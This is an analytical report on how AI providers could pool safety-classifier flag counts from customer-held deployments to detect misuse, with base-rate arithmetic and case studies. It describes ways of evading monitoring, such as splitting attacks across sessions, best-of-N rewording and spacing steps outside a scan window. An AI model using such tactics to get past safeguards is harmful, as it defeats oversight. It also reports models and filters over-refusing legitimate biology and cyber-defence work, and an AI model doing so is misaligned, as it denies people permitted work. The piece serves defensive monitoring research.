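# What pooled flag rates from on-premise AI deployments can reveal about emerging misuse

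## What a provider receives when customers keep the content

Companies that develop large AI models monitor traffic to those models for misuse, such as attempts to break into computer networks, commit fraud or develop biological weapons. Safety classifiers do much of this monitoring. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the documentation for an AWS service that offers many companies' models, defines a classifier as an algorithm that processes a model's inputs and outputs and assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. When the confidence passes a threshold, the classifier raises a flag. Ordinarily, an employee of the developer can then read the conversation and find out whether the user is an attacker, a security engineer testing her own company's systems, or a novelist.

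Some customers run the model on their own machines or keep conversation records in storage they control, so nobody at the developer reads their prompts. The developer learns only that something matched a category of misuse, perhaps how severe the match was, and roughly when it happened. One such notice is weak evidence. But a developer with hundreds of these customers could add up the notices, much as a public health agency counts emergency visits without opening patients' files, and look for misuse that is new, growing, or coordinated.

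The provider is the company that develops the model and receives the flags. A deployment is one customer's installation or account, whose content the provider cannot read. A session is one conversation, or one task that an AI agent carries out. A flag is a classifier's report that a session matched a misuse category. It does not include the session's text. The flag rate is the share of sessions in a period that are flagged, and the pooled count is the total number of flags across many deployments. The baseline is the count to expect if nothing has changed.

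In an invented example, a hospital group runs 40,000 sessions in one week and the classifier flags 12 of them, a rate of 0.03%. A law firm runs 5,000 sessions and the classifier flags 6, a rate of 0.12%. Together they have 18 flags in 45,000 sessions, a pooled rate of 0.04%. The law firm's rate is four times the hospital group's, but the provider cannot tell whether that reflects an intruder or a team of lawyers working on a computer-crime case. If a later week had 36 flags in 90,000 sessions, the pooled count would double but the rate would still be 0.04%.

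### Why banks and hospitals refuse

Customers withhold content more because of rules about who may see it than out of a desire for secrecy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, consulted more than 100 customers on the problem. It reported in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many of them work under rules governing who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. They accepted that a person should look at a flag, but wanted it to be one of their own staff, already trained and cleared for the material.

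A company that lets a new vendor store sensitive data may also have to notify all its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. US hospitals must also comply with HIPAA, a health-privacy law, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* requires a signed agreement before customers send patient information through eligible services. Government agencies have similar duties, and some work on classified networks with no outside connection.

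Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) describes how Anthropic worked for months with eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo. The members set conditions on who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when, if ever, a human could look at the data.

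### Three places for the model and its logs

In an on-premise deployment, the model runs on hardware that the customer controls. Google, for example, offers its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, equipment that a customer can keep in its own building and, in one version, run with no link to the outside. A disconnected machine sends nothing to the provider automatically. A weekly file of flag counts could leave only with the customer's consent, on a disk or through a one-way connection.

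In a cloud deployment with customer-held logs, the model processes prompts in a data centre run by the provider or a cloud company, but the lasting record of prompts and responses sits in storage the customer controls. Software scans the record there and sends out flags.

Most commonly, the model runs in the cloud and its provider keeps the logs. OpenAI, for example, logs API use by default to monitor for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. They may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. A provider that has this text can read a flagged session, compare it with another customer's, or run a newer classifier on earlier traffic.

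The best-documented flag-only systems run in the cloud and leave the logs with the customer. There seems to be no equally detailed public account of a model on a customer's own hardware sending safety reports back to the provider. The arithmetic of flag counts is the same wherever the classifier runs, but a provider that serves the requests itself also knows how many there were and which model answered them, and it can replace the classifier everywhere on the same day. When the model runs on the customer's hardware, the provider depends on the customer for all of this. The customer may install an update months after its release, and could switch the classifier off.

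### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026 and opened a public beta on 23 November. EFS concerns Covered Models, which Anthropic defines in *Covered Models* as models whose abilities, for instance in software engineering or cybersecurity, are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. In November, the list ran from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both from June, to version 5.2 of each.

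To set this up, the customer supplies a storage account at Amazon or Google, with its own encryption keys, access policies and audit logs; support for Microsoft's cloud is to follow. When an employee or an agent sends a request, the model answers as usual, and the older classifiers that check single requests in real time still apply. The system then writes an encrypted record, which Anthropic calls Sealed Safety Data, to the customer's storage. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the record may include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning. On Anthropic's own platform, the arrangement covers requests through one interface, the Messages API, but not data that other features store, such as uploaded files.

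Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. When they find something, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* reports that a case contains no prompts or responses, and that the customer's security team can fetch it from storage or feed it into the software that collects its other security alerts. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi lists the case's fields, which include a harm category, a case status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts.

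Any pooling depends on what Anthropic itself receives, which is not fully clear. According to the September announcement, flags would go directly to the customer, and Help Net Security took this to mean that nobody at Anthropic reads them. By November, the account had changed or at least become more detailed. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, a Bloomberg report, Metz cites Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, as saying that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot access the data behind it. Abdullahi likewise reports that Anthropic receives "monitoring metadata", and adds that the customer reports back after its review. These later statements are the better guide because they describe the product as released, but they leave open whether Anthropic's copy of an alert has every field that the customer's copy has.

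The frequency of the scans is uncertain too. Turow spoke of "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean a scan every 15 minutes, a scan that takes 15 minutes, or a scan of 15 minutes' worth of traffic. The last reading fits badly with the requirement that customers keep the records for 30 days, which would have little point if no scan looked back more than 15 minutes. Anthropic has not said how long the rolling window is, and Help Net Security points out that an attacker who spaces out the steps of an operation widely enough could fall outside it. The length of the window therefore affects which misuse can produce a flag at all, while the interval between scans hardly matters for weekly counts.

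Accounts also differ on whether customers can read the records in their own storage. Exame, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. Abdullahi reports that the security team reviews the flagged transcripts. Both could be true if reviewers take the identifiers from a Safety Case and look up the same conversations in their own applications' logs, though neither report describes this. A bank with good application logs could then investigate properly, but a customer without them would have only a category and an identifier to judge from, which would make its reports to the provider less useful.

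However, Anthropic reserves the right in its documentation to keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention, whose prompts the provider normally discards after processing. Anthropic does not explain there how this right applies to EFS. If it applied in full, Anthropic could hold the text of the flagged sessions, which matter most. That would contradict the public description of EFS.

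### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its counterpart, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It extends OpenAI's existing checks, which evaluate each interaction alone, to patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's automated systems monitor the interactions. In the main version, the customer must configure storage that it controls, and the content stays there.

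When the system identifies a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's diagram of the process shows that OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide on enforcement, for example against an account. The customer investigates using information in its own systems and can choose to share some of the content to appeal a decision, explain legitimate work or help with an inquiry into confirmed abuse.

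A second version keeps the content on OpenAI's infrastructure in encrypted form. In the August preview, the customer was to control the keys so that OpenAI's staff could not open the records. In its later documentation, OpenAI calls this version Private Retention with Private Safety Processing and excludes the content from human review unless the law requires it. For one interface, the Decisions API, OpenAI says it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. A provider that examines a sample in one place and all traffic in another must know the sampling fraction so that it can scale up the flags from the sample before adding the two sets.

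OpenAI's promise not to look at customers' content has two exceptions. If its classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material. Under what it calls Safety Retention, OpenAI may also withdraw the usual protections for a specific customer, with written notice, where it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read any of that customer's sessions that classifiers flag. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now refers readers to one. Metz adds that OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts from the company even while its machines process them.

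### Who could add up the counts

A bank may buy Claude directly from Anthropic, or through Amazon or Google. Help Net Security reports that with Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed Claude, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the entire data flow stays within its environment. Amazon can then count flags across its Bedrock customers, Google across its own customers, and Anthropic across the customers it serves directly. An attacker active at ten companies on each of the three platforms would appear as a small change in each provider's figures, unless somebody combined the figures.

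Turow's remark that Anthropic also gets an alert suggests that some information reaches the model provider, but Amazon's documents leave it unclear whether this includes counts. The June 2026 text from AWS said that Amazon's classifiers detected harmful content and recurring behaviour, and that Amazon "may compile and share classifier metrics with third-party model providers". A later edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, written for Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, omits that sentence. It rules out sharing retained inputs and outputs with model providers but does not mention metrics. Amazon may have stopped sharing counts, never shared them in that region, or merely rewritten the page. Even the earlier wording only allowed Amazon to share metrics and did not commit it to a regular feed of counts in an agreed format.

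The same later edition shows how much deployments on a single platform can differ. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Amazon keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the flagged traffic. Customers eligible for EFS have zero retention until the end of 2026, and until they move to EFS, nobody can scan their sessions for patterns over time. When such a customer switches, multi-session behaviour can be flagged for the first time, so the customer's flag count may jump even though its users' behaviour hasn't changed.

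### The retention dispute

These designs came out of a disagreement over how much customer content a provider needs to see. In April 2026, Anthropic noted that it had finished an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. In June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and required all prompts and responses for both to be kept for 30 days, even for customers accustomed to zero retention.

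Its argument starts from how serious misuse looks in the logs. A capable attacker splits an operation into many tasks and spreads them over sessions and accounts, so that each request passes as ordinary work. Someone with a stolen corporate key is hard to spot for the same reason, and only a change in behaviour over days reveals the theft. Anthropic's help centre also mentions "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. A system that checks each request and immediately discards it will miss the first two and treat the third only as unconnected refusals. Detecting these patterns therefore requires someone to keep the text long enough to connect the requests.

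In a report that Metz quotes, Anthropic expected the policy to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", and it was. On Bedrock, the June terms required customers to let their data leave Amazon's security boundary. *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, from the research firm Securosis, argued that this removed the reason to buy Claude through Amazon. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the retained data stays inside the cloud company's environment.

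OpenAI answered in August, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two positions. OpenAI did not dispute that detection needs context. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives OpenAI's own example of conversations that each resemble ordinary research but together suggest someone is preparing a cyberattack. OpenAI denied that its employees had to be able to read those conversations. It argued that software can find the pattern where the text is already stored, that a category and a severity are enough to decide on enforcement, and that the customer is better placed to investigate.

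Anthropic has the stronger case that somebody must keep the text, and its rival effectively conceded the point. The further claim that Anthropic itself must keep it was always weaker, and with EFS Anthropic has stopped insisting on it. Anthropic also never showed that 30 days was the right retention period. Help Net Security notes that the company argued only for "a meaningful period of time".

Still, customer-held designs limit what the provider can learn. Its staff cannot open a flagged session to check whether the classifier was right, and under EFS Anthropic does not train its classifiers on the data, so mistakes in these deployments do little to improve the next version. Comparing customers is also harder. Each organisation's records stay in its own storage, where a scan can link that organisation's sessions and accounts, but neither company describes a scan that compares one customer's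 text with another's. If the same person is probing a bank in New York and an insurer in Munich, the provider may have only their flags to connect the two. In these announcements, neither company supported its position with figures on how much misuse each arrangement catches.

### The least that pooling requires

A provider that wants to pool flags needs other data along with them. The table lists the minimum, with invented values for one deployment in one week.

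| Field | Example | Error if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Offensive cyber | A rise in one kind of misuse disappears in the total |
| Severity | High | Twenty idle questions count as much as twenty working attacks |
| Period | 2–8 November | Late reports look like a sudden surge |
| Number of sessions | 40,000 | Growth in use looks like growth in misuse |
| Classifier version | 3.2 | A stricter threshold looks like a change in behaviour |
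| Model version | Released in November | Nobody can compare use before and after an upgrade |

OpenAI says it sees two of the fields, category and severity. Abdullahi's list for Anthropic's Safety Cases includes category but not severity, though the list may be incomplete. In the cloud, the service's operator can fill in most of the other fields from its own records, because it has to meter use to bill for it. An on-premise deployment would have to report all six. A customer might hesitate to share the number of sessions, since it reveals how heavily the organisation relies on the model.

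A Safety Case can cover several transcripts, so providers also need to be careful about which unit they count. If an intruder's work over three days touches 40 sessions, one provider might record one case and another might record 40 flags, and the sum of the two would be meaningless. To calculate a flag rate as defined above, the provider needs the number of flagged sessions in each case. Cases are a better unit for counting incidents.

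There appears to be no published study that pools flags from deployments where customers keep the content, so for now we can judge whether pooling works only from statistics, reasoning about how classifiers behave, and experience in other fields that count events without reading the records behind them. Providers would want to use the counts to answer three questions. The first is whether customers' users have begun novel misuse, meaning a method or purpose that the classifier's categories and training examples don't cover. The second is whether a more capable model has changed how much people misuse it or what they attempt with it. The third is whether flags at several deployments belong to one campaign, meaning misuse with a common author or tool, as in an operation against roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic documented in September 2026.

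## From flag rates to misuse rates: the base-rate problem

All three questions are about misuse, but the provider counts flags. The flag rate differs from the misuse rate because a classifier misses some misuse and flags some legitimate work. Prevalence is the true share of sessions that are misuse. Sensitivity is the share of misuse sessions that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate sessions that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are real misuse. The provider cannot determine any of these four quantities from flags alone.

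### The flag-rate equation

Every flag comes from either a misuse session or a legitimate one. Misuse sessions make up a share of traffic equal to the prevalence, and the classifier flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Legitimate sessions make up the rest, and the classifier flags those at the false-positive rate. Adding the two gives:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

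The first product is the rate of true flags. Dividing it by the whole gives the precision:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ flag rate

If 200 deployments each handle 10,000 sessions a day and one session in 100,000 is misuse, the two million daily sessions include 20 cases of misuse. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% flags 16 of them and misses four. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 2,000 of the almost two million legitimate sessions. The flag rate is then 0.1008%, and the precision is 16 out of 2,016, or about 0.8%. The prevalence of one in 100,000 is a guess, since there seems to be no published figure for deployments of this kind.

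If misuse doubles overnight, the provider should expect 2,032 flags a day instead of 2,016. But daily counts also vary by chance. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of these swings, is about the square root of the expected count. The square root of 2,016 is about 45, so the 16 extra flags are only about a third of a standard deviation, too small a change to notice.

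Waiting helps, because extra flags accumulate in proportion to the number of days, while chance variation grows only with the square root of the number of days. A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations, which chance alone exceeds about once in 700 tries. The doubling reaches that level after about 71 days, with some 1,136 extra flags and a standard deviation of 378. This assumes that the provider knows the baseline exactly. If it had to estimate the baseline from an equally long period beforehand, it would need about 142 days before the change and another 142 after it.

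With a false-positive rate of 0.001%, a hundred times lower, the same doubling is almost visible within a day:

| | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| False flags a day | 2,000 | 20 |
| True flags a day | 16 | 16 |
| Precision | 0.8% | 44% |
| Standard deviation of the daily count | 45 | 6 |
| Extra flags a day if misuse doubles | 16 | 16 |
| Size of the rise on the first day | 0.36 standard deviations | 2.7 standard deviations |
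| Days until it reaches three standard deviations | 71 | 2 |

Improving sensitivity helps much less. If a classifier caught all 20 misuse sessions but still had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the doubling would take about 45 days to detect.

### The same problem in intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in computer security. It considers a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The detection rate mattered far less. At the stricter false-positive rate, catching 70% of attacks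 instead of all of them lowered the share of alarms that were real from 66% to 58%.

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare its target is. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. In published tests, several systems had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement allowed.

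He was worried that the person who has to answer the alarms soon stops believing them. That worry applies to the customers here, because each of the 200 deployments would receive about ten false flags a day and a true one every twelve or thirteen days. But a provider that only counts flags doesn't have to believe any particular one. Counting can still work at a precision that might make answering each alarm hopeless, because chance variation averages out over a long enough period. A mistake about the false-positive rate itself would remain however long the provider counted.

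### Correcting for the classifier's errors

If a provider knows the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, it can solve the flag-rate equation for prevalence. Epidemiologists call the result the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two authors who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the 200 deployments, this is (0.1008% − 0.1%) ÷ (80% − 0.1%) = 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The correction gives the right answer because both error rates are known exactly in this example.

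Suppose instead that the provider believes the false-positive rate is 0.101% when it is really 0.100%. The numerator becomes 0.1008% − 0.101%, which is negative, and the estimate comes out at minus five misuse sessions a day. Underestimating the false-positive rate is more dangerous because the resulting estimate looks plausible. If the true rate rises from 0.100% to 0.101% and the provider doesn't notice, 20 more flags arrive each day, which is more than the 16 that a doubling of misuse would add. The provider would then estimate 45 misuse sessions a day when there are still only 20.

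*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the correction gives negative prevalence estimates, which are meaningless, whenever the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often pairs of peer-review comments are similar, sets negative estimates to zero. A provider that did the same would lose a useful warning. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that an impossible estimate means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed data, so at least one of the assumptions is wrong. With 2,016 flags in two million sessions, for instance, the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.1008%, apart from chance. But it could be anything below that, so even if the provider is sure of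 the 80% sensitivity, the flag rate alone fits any prevalence from zero to about 126 in 100,000.

Another example from Edwards and colleagues shows how much the correction depends on checking the test. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. A separate study had compared the test with a more reliable one and found one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. If the study had found two false positives instead of one, the estimate would have been negative.

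A provider needs far greater accuracy than that. It would have to check about ten million legitimate sessions to reduce the standard error of a 0.1% false-positive rate to 0.001 percentage points, and an error of that size could still make the estimated misuse rate negative. In practice, a reviewer could read just the 10,000 or so sessions that the classifier flagged, since nearly all the others are legitimate. But that reviewer could count the cases of actual misuse directly and would hardly need to correct for false positives.

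The correction can also fail because sensitivity is too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that judges the work of AI agents handling transactions and detects only about a fifth of the known patterns of error. In one batch, the judge raised no flags, and no formula can recover a prevalence from zero flags. The paper advises treating any rate from such a judge as a large undercount. That advice is sound where false positives are negligible, but it would be badly wrong for the 200 deployments, where the flag rate is a hundred times the prevalence.

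### Published error rates

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports some of the few published figures from real traffic. The paper tests classifiers that block attempts to get dangerous information out of a model. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a more robust system that needed less compute and focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system scored real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on them, and flagged 0.05% of them.

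That figure is a share of all queries, including any harmful ones, so it is a flag rate, not a false-positive rate. False flags cannot outnumber all flags, so at most about 0.05% of legitimate queries raised one. A session with 20 queries has 20 chances to raise a flag, so the share of sessions flagged could be considerably higher. The flag rate also depends on which stage of the system the provider counts. A lightweight first-stage classifier passed about 5.5% of traffic to a more careful second one, and a provider that counted those referrals as flags would report about a hundred times as many.

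If 0.05% of sessions in the 200 deployments raised a flag, the provider would receive 1,000 flags a day. Sixteen of them would be true, as before, so the precision would be 1.6%, and the doubling would take about 35 days to show. The assumed false-positive rate of 0.1% is therefore realistic for a good production classifier with a narrow subject. It may well be optimistic for one that covers cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions.

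Freely available classifiers do far worse in tests. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three of them on 13 public datasets of attacks and harmless requests. On average, they flagged 6% to 10% of the safe inputs and missed 46% to 59% of the inputs they should have flagged. Even at a 6% false-positive rate, the 200 deployments would produce 120,000 false flags a day, and only about one flag in 12,000 would be real. But these datasets contain many requests chosen to be difficult, so ordinary office work would probably produce fewer errors.

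Precision figures from benchmarks are even less useful, because precision depends on how much of the test set is misuse. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks classifiers by their F1 score, which combines precision with sensitivity, on three test sets. In one, XSTest, 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. In another, ToxicChat, about 7% are. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 99.8% on XSTest, 98% on ToxicChat and 0.8% in the 200 deployments.

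### A bank, a biology firm and a security firm

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate don't depend on prevalence in this way, but they can't be measured once and used everywhere because both depend on what people write. Developers set a classifier's threshold so that only a chosen share of harmless test prompts score above it. If customers' harmless prompts look more dangerous than the test prompts, a larger share of them will score above the threshold.

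Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Beyond AUROC*. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts from ToxicChat, depending on the language model it was protecting. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. Setting the threshold on real prompts instead brought the rate close to its target. These were research detectors with thresholds based on only 200 prompts, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial products.

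By contrast, two earlier Anthropic systems refused a smaller share of production traffic than of the public dataset WildChat. Cunningham and colleagues set each system's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, but on Anthropic's production traffic the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Systems with the same refusal rate on a public dataset can thus differ by nearly a factor of two in use, and no one could have predicted from the WildChat rate which would be higher.

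A bank's traffic is mostly reports, spreadsheets and code, so its false-positive rate may be lower than a public chatbot's. The bank's fraud team is an exception, since it may paste in phishing emails all day. Nobody seems to have published figures for banks.

There is more evidence for biology. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found refusals on routine descriptions of inherited metabolic diseases and on questions from medical exams. The refusal rates were well above the average Anthropic reports for its safeguards, which is under 5% of sessions. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic's biology classifier was responsible. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested several models on 107 life-science tasks. When the tasks were worded as ordinary requests, the models refused legitimate research more often than the threats constructed for the test. In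 most set-ups, the provider's filter accounted for more of the refusals than the model itself did. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that their first-stage classifier flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a conventional classifier did. If a biology firm's false-positive rate were 2%, its 10,000 sessions a day would produce 200 false flags, the same number as 20 average deployments combined.

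A security firm has a similar problem, because its staff routinely analyse malware and look for weaknesses. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) documents models refusing legitimate requests from defenders, using data from NCCDC, a US collegiate cyber-defence competition. A model can refuse without any classifier raising a flag, so these refusals are only indirect evidence about flag rates. Still, it is also hard for a classifier to tell a defender from an attacker using only the text.

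Sensitivity also varies with the kind of attack. Tehabsim and colleagues tested one detector against prompts that carry a specially constructed suffix. It caught all of them when protecting a Mistral model but 0.2% when protecting Llama 3. A single figure such as 80% is therefore an average over some mixture of attacks, and the attackers at a particular bank may use a different mixture.

### Whether only changes matter

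A provider could reply that it only needs to know whether misuse is growing, not how much there is. On this view, if 2,000 false flags arrive every day, they are part of the baseline, and a lasting rise in the daily total above 2,016 still means more misuse.

If sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay fixed, the change in the flag rate equals (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × the change in prevalence. The constant baseline of false flags cancels out, so the provider doesn't need to know its size.

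But precision still determines how large the change looks. When misuse doubles, the flag count rises by a fraction equal to the old precision, which is 0.8% in the first version of the example and 44% in the version with the better classifier. A 0.8% rise in false flags from any other cause would look the same as the first of these. To rule that out, the provider would have to be sure that the false-positive rate had stayed constant to within one part in a hundred for the two months or more that it takes to detect the doubling.

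Changes in the mix of traffic can easily break that condition, even if the false-positive rate for each kind of work stays the same. Suppose 95% of legitimate sessions are ordinary office work, with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and 5% are technical work in security or biology, with a rate of 1.05%. The overall rate is then 0.1%, as before. If the technical share grows to 5.1%, the overall rate rises to 0.101% and produces 20 more false flags each day, which is more than a doubling of misuse would add. That shift could happen if a security firm wins a contract or a hospital group opens the model to its research laboratories. A new version of the classifier could also raise the overall rate this much overnight.

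A drop in the classifier's sensitivity can hide a real rise in misuse. If misuse doubles from 20 to 40 sessions a day while attackers switch to methods that the classifier catches only 40% of the time, down from 80%, the provider still receives 16 true flags a day.

The reply works much better for large changes. If misuse rose twentyfold, 304 extra flags would arrive each day, nearly seven standard deviations. For false positives to add that many flags, their rate would have to climb from 0.1% to about 0.115%, a change that a provider could more easily trace to a new customer or a software update. If the false-positive rate is 0.001%, even a doubling of misuse is hard to confuse with a change in false positives, because their rate would have to rise by four-fifths to add as many flags. But comparing one month's flags with another's doesn't avoid the base-rate problem when the increase is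 small and the category is full of false alarms.

### Reading a random sample

Social media companies face a version of this problem and solve it by looking at the content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures the share of each day's views that goes to content that breaks a given rule. Pinterest draws a random sample of the day's content, labels each item as violating or not, and calculates the share from the labels.

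Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would consist almost entirely of harmless pictures. Pinterest therefore makes the sampler more likely to pick items that many people saw or that its safety models score as risky. It then corrects for this by giving those items less weight, so an item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much. The sampling method raised the proportion of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, and the weighting keeps the estimate unbiased. Because the safety models affect only which items are sampled, not how they are labeled, Pinterest can replace a model or change its threshold without creating a false trend.

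The labels have to come from a person or model that reads the content. *How Pinterest Built a Real‑Time Radar for Violative Content using AI* (Farooq, Manickavasagam and Dobi, 2025) reports that Pinterest used to have at least two people review each item independently, and could run a large study only about every six months. Now a language model labels a sample every day. Before a measurement goes into use, the model's labels are checked against the majority verdict of three human reviewers. After that, people check a random part of each day's sample.

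Dobi and colleagues check the labelling model because it is itself a classifier, so the flag-rate equation applies to it too. They calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeller has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of its positive labels are wrong. Pinterest treats a sudden rise in measured prevalence as suspect until experts have reviewed the items that contributed most to it. As a rule of thumb, it applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. For the 200 deployments, the false-positive rate is 99% of the measured rate.

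AI misuse may also be much rarer than the violations Pinterest measures, though the company keeps their true levels confidential. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three representative policy areas. A simple random sample of 100,000 sessions from the 200 deployments would contain one misuse session on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. To estimate the prevalence to within about 20%, reviewers would need to find around 25 misuse sessions. They would have to read 2.5 million sessions to do so, which is more than a full day's traffic.

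Reviewing only the 2,016 flagged sessions is manageable and covers 16 of the 20 misuse sessions. But a customer whose staff do this will miss the other four, which are among almost two million unflagged sessions. Finding them requires reviewing a sample of unflagged traffic too, preferably weighted towards sessions that scored just below the threshold. Without that sample, the provider can learn the classifier's precision but not its sensitivity.

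The provider can do this for traffic it is allowed to read, such as consumer chats, but the resulting error rates may not fit a bank. For customer-held content, the obvious alternative is to have software read it. Faulkner and colleagues tested this by training or prompting separate models to judge whether a safety classifier's decision was right, using only labelled examples from other datasets. Their best evaluators were right about 79% to 84% of the time, compared with 58% to 69% for assuming that the classifier was always right. This is an improvement, but the accuracy is still far too low when misuse is rare. An evaluator that misjudged one in six of the 2,000 false flags would accept more than 300 of them as genuine, along with at most 16 true flags.

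In a stricter test, the evaluator saw only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each prompt, designed so that nobody could reconstruct the text. Most of the benefit disappeared. Depending on the safety classifier, accuracy ranged from half a percentage point worse to three points better than assuming every decision was right.

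## What pooling many deployments adds and hides

Pooling flags from more deployments makes chance variation smaller relative to the count, though it cannot correct a mistaken false-positive rate. Suppose flags rise by 10% at each of 200 deployments, which together produce about 2,016 flags a day. A single deployment goes from about ten flags a day to eleven, and nobody would notice because its daily count has a standard deviation of 3.2. The pooled count rises by 202, which is 4.5 times its standard deviation of 45, so the change shows on the first day.

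Adding deployments makes a rise in flags easier to detect, just as adding days does. With n similar deployments, the pool has n times as many extra flags as a single deployment, but its standard deviation is only √n times as large. The rise is therefore √n times larger relative to the standard deviation, or about 14 times for 200 deployments.

Pooling makes a rise at a single deployment harder to see. If flags at one bank quadruple from ten to 40 a day, the bank's own count rises by more than nine standard deviations, but the pooled count rises by only 0.7. A rise must reach more than about 14 of the 200 deployments to be clearer in the pooled count than in one affected deployment's count. Allévius and Höhle (2017) argue similarly in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* that people on the spot almost always notice a large local outbreak of disease, so automated monitoring adds most when cases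 are scattered across regions.

The √n gain also depends on the deployments' random swings being independent, the same deployments reporting throughout, and sessions being comparable across deployments. All three are doubtful in practice.

### Swings that customers share

Deployments' flag counts stop being independent when one event changes what many customers type. After a serious software flaw is discovered, security teams may ask their models how attackers could exploit it, and the classifier will flag some of those questions. Suppose such events move every deployment's flag count up or down together, with a standard deviation of 5% from one day to the next. In a pool that expects 2,016 flags, that is about 101 flags. Chance variation has a standard deviation of about 45, so the total standard deviation is √(101² + 45²), or about 110.

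The 10% rise is now only 1.8 standard deviations. Signing up more customers would barely help, because the shared swing grows in proportion to the count. A 10% rise against a 5% shared swing can't exceed two standard deviations, however large the pool is.

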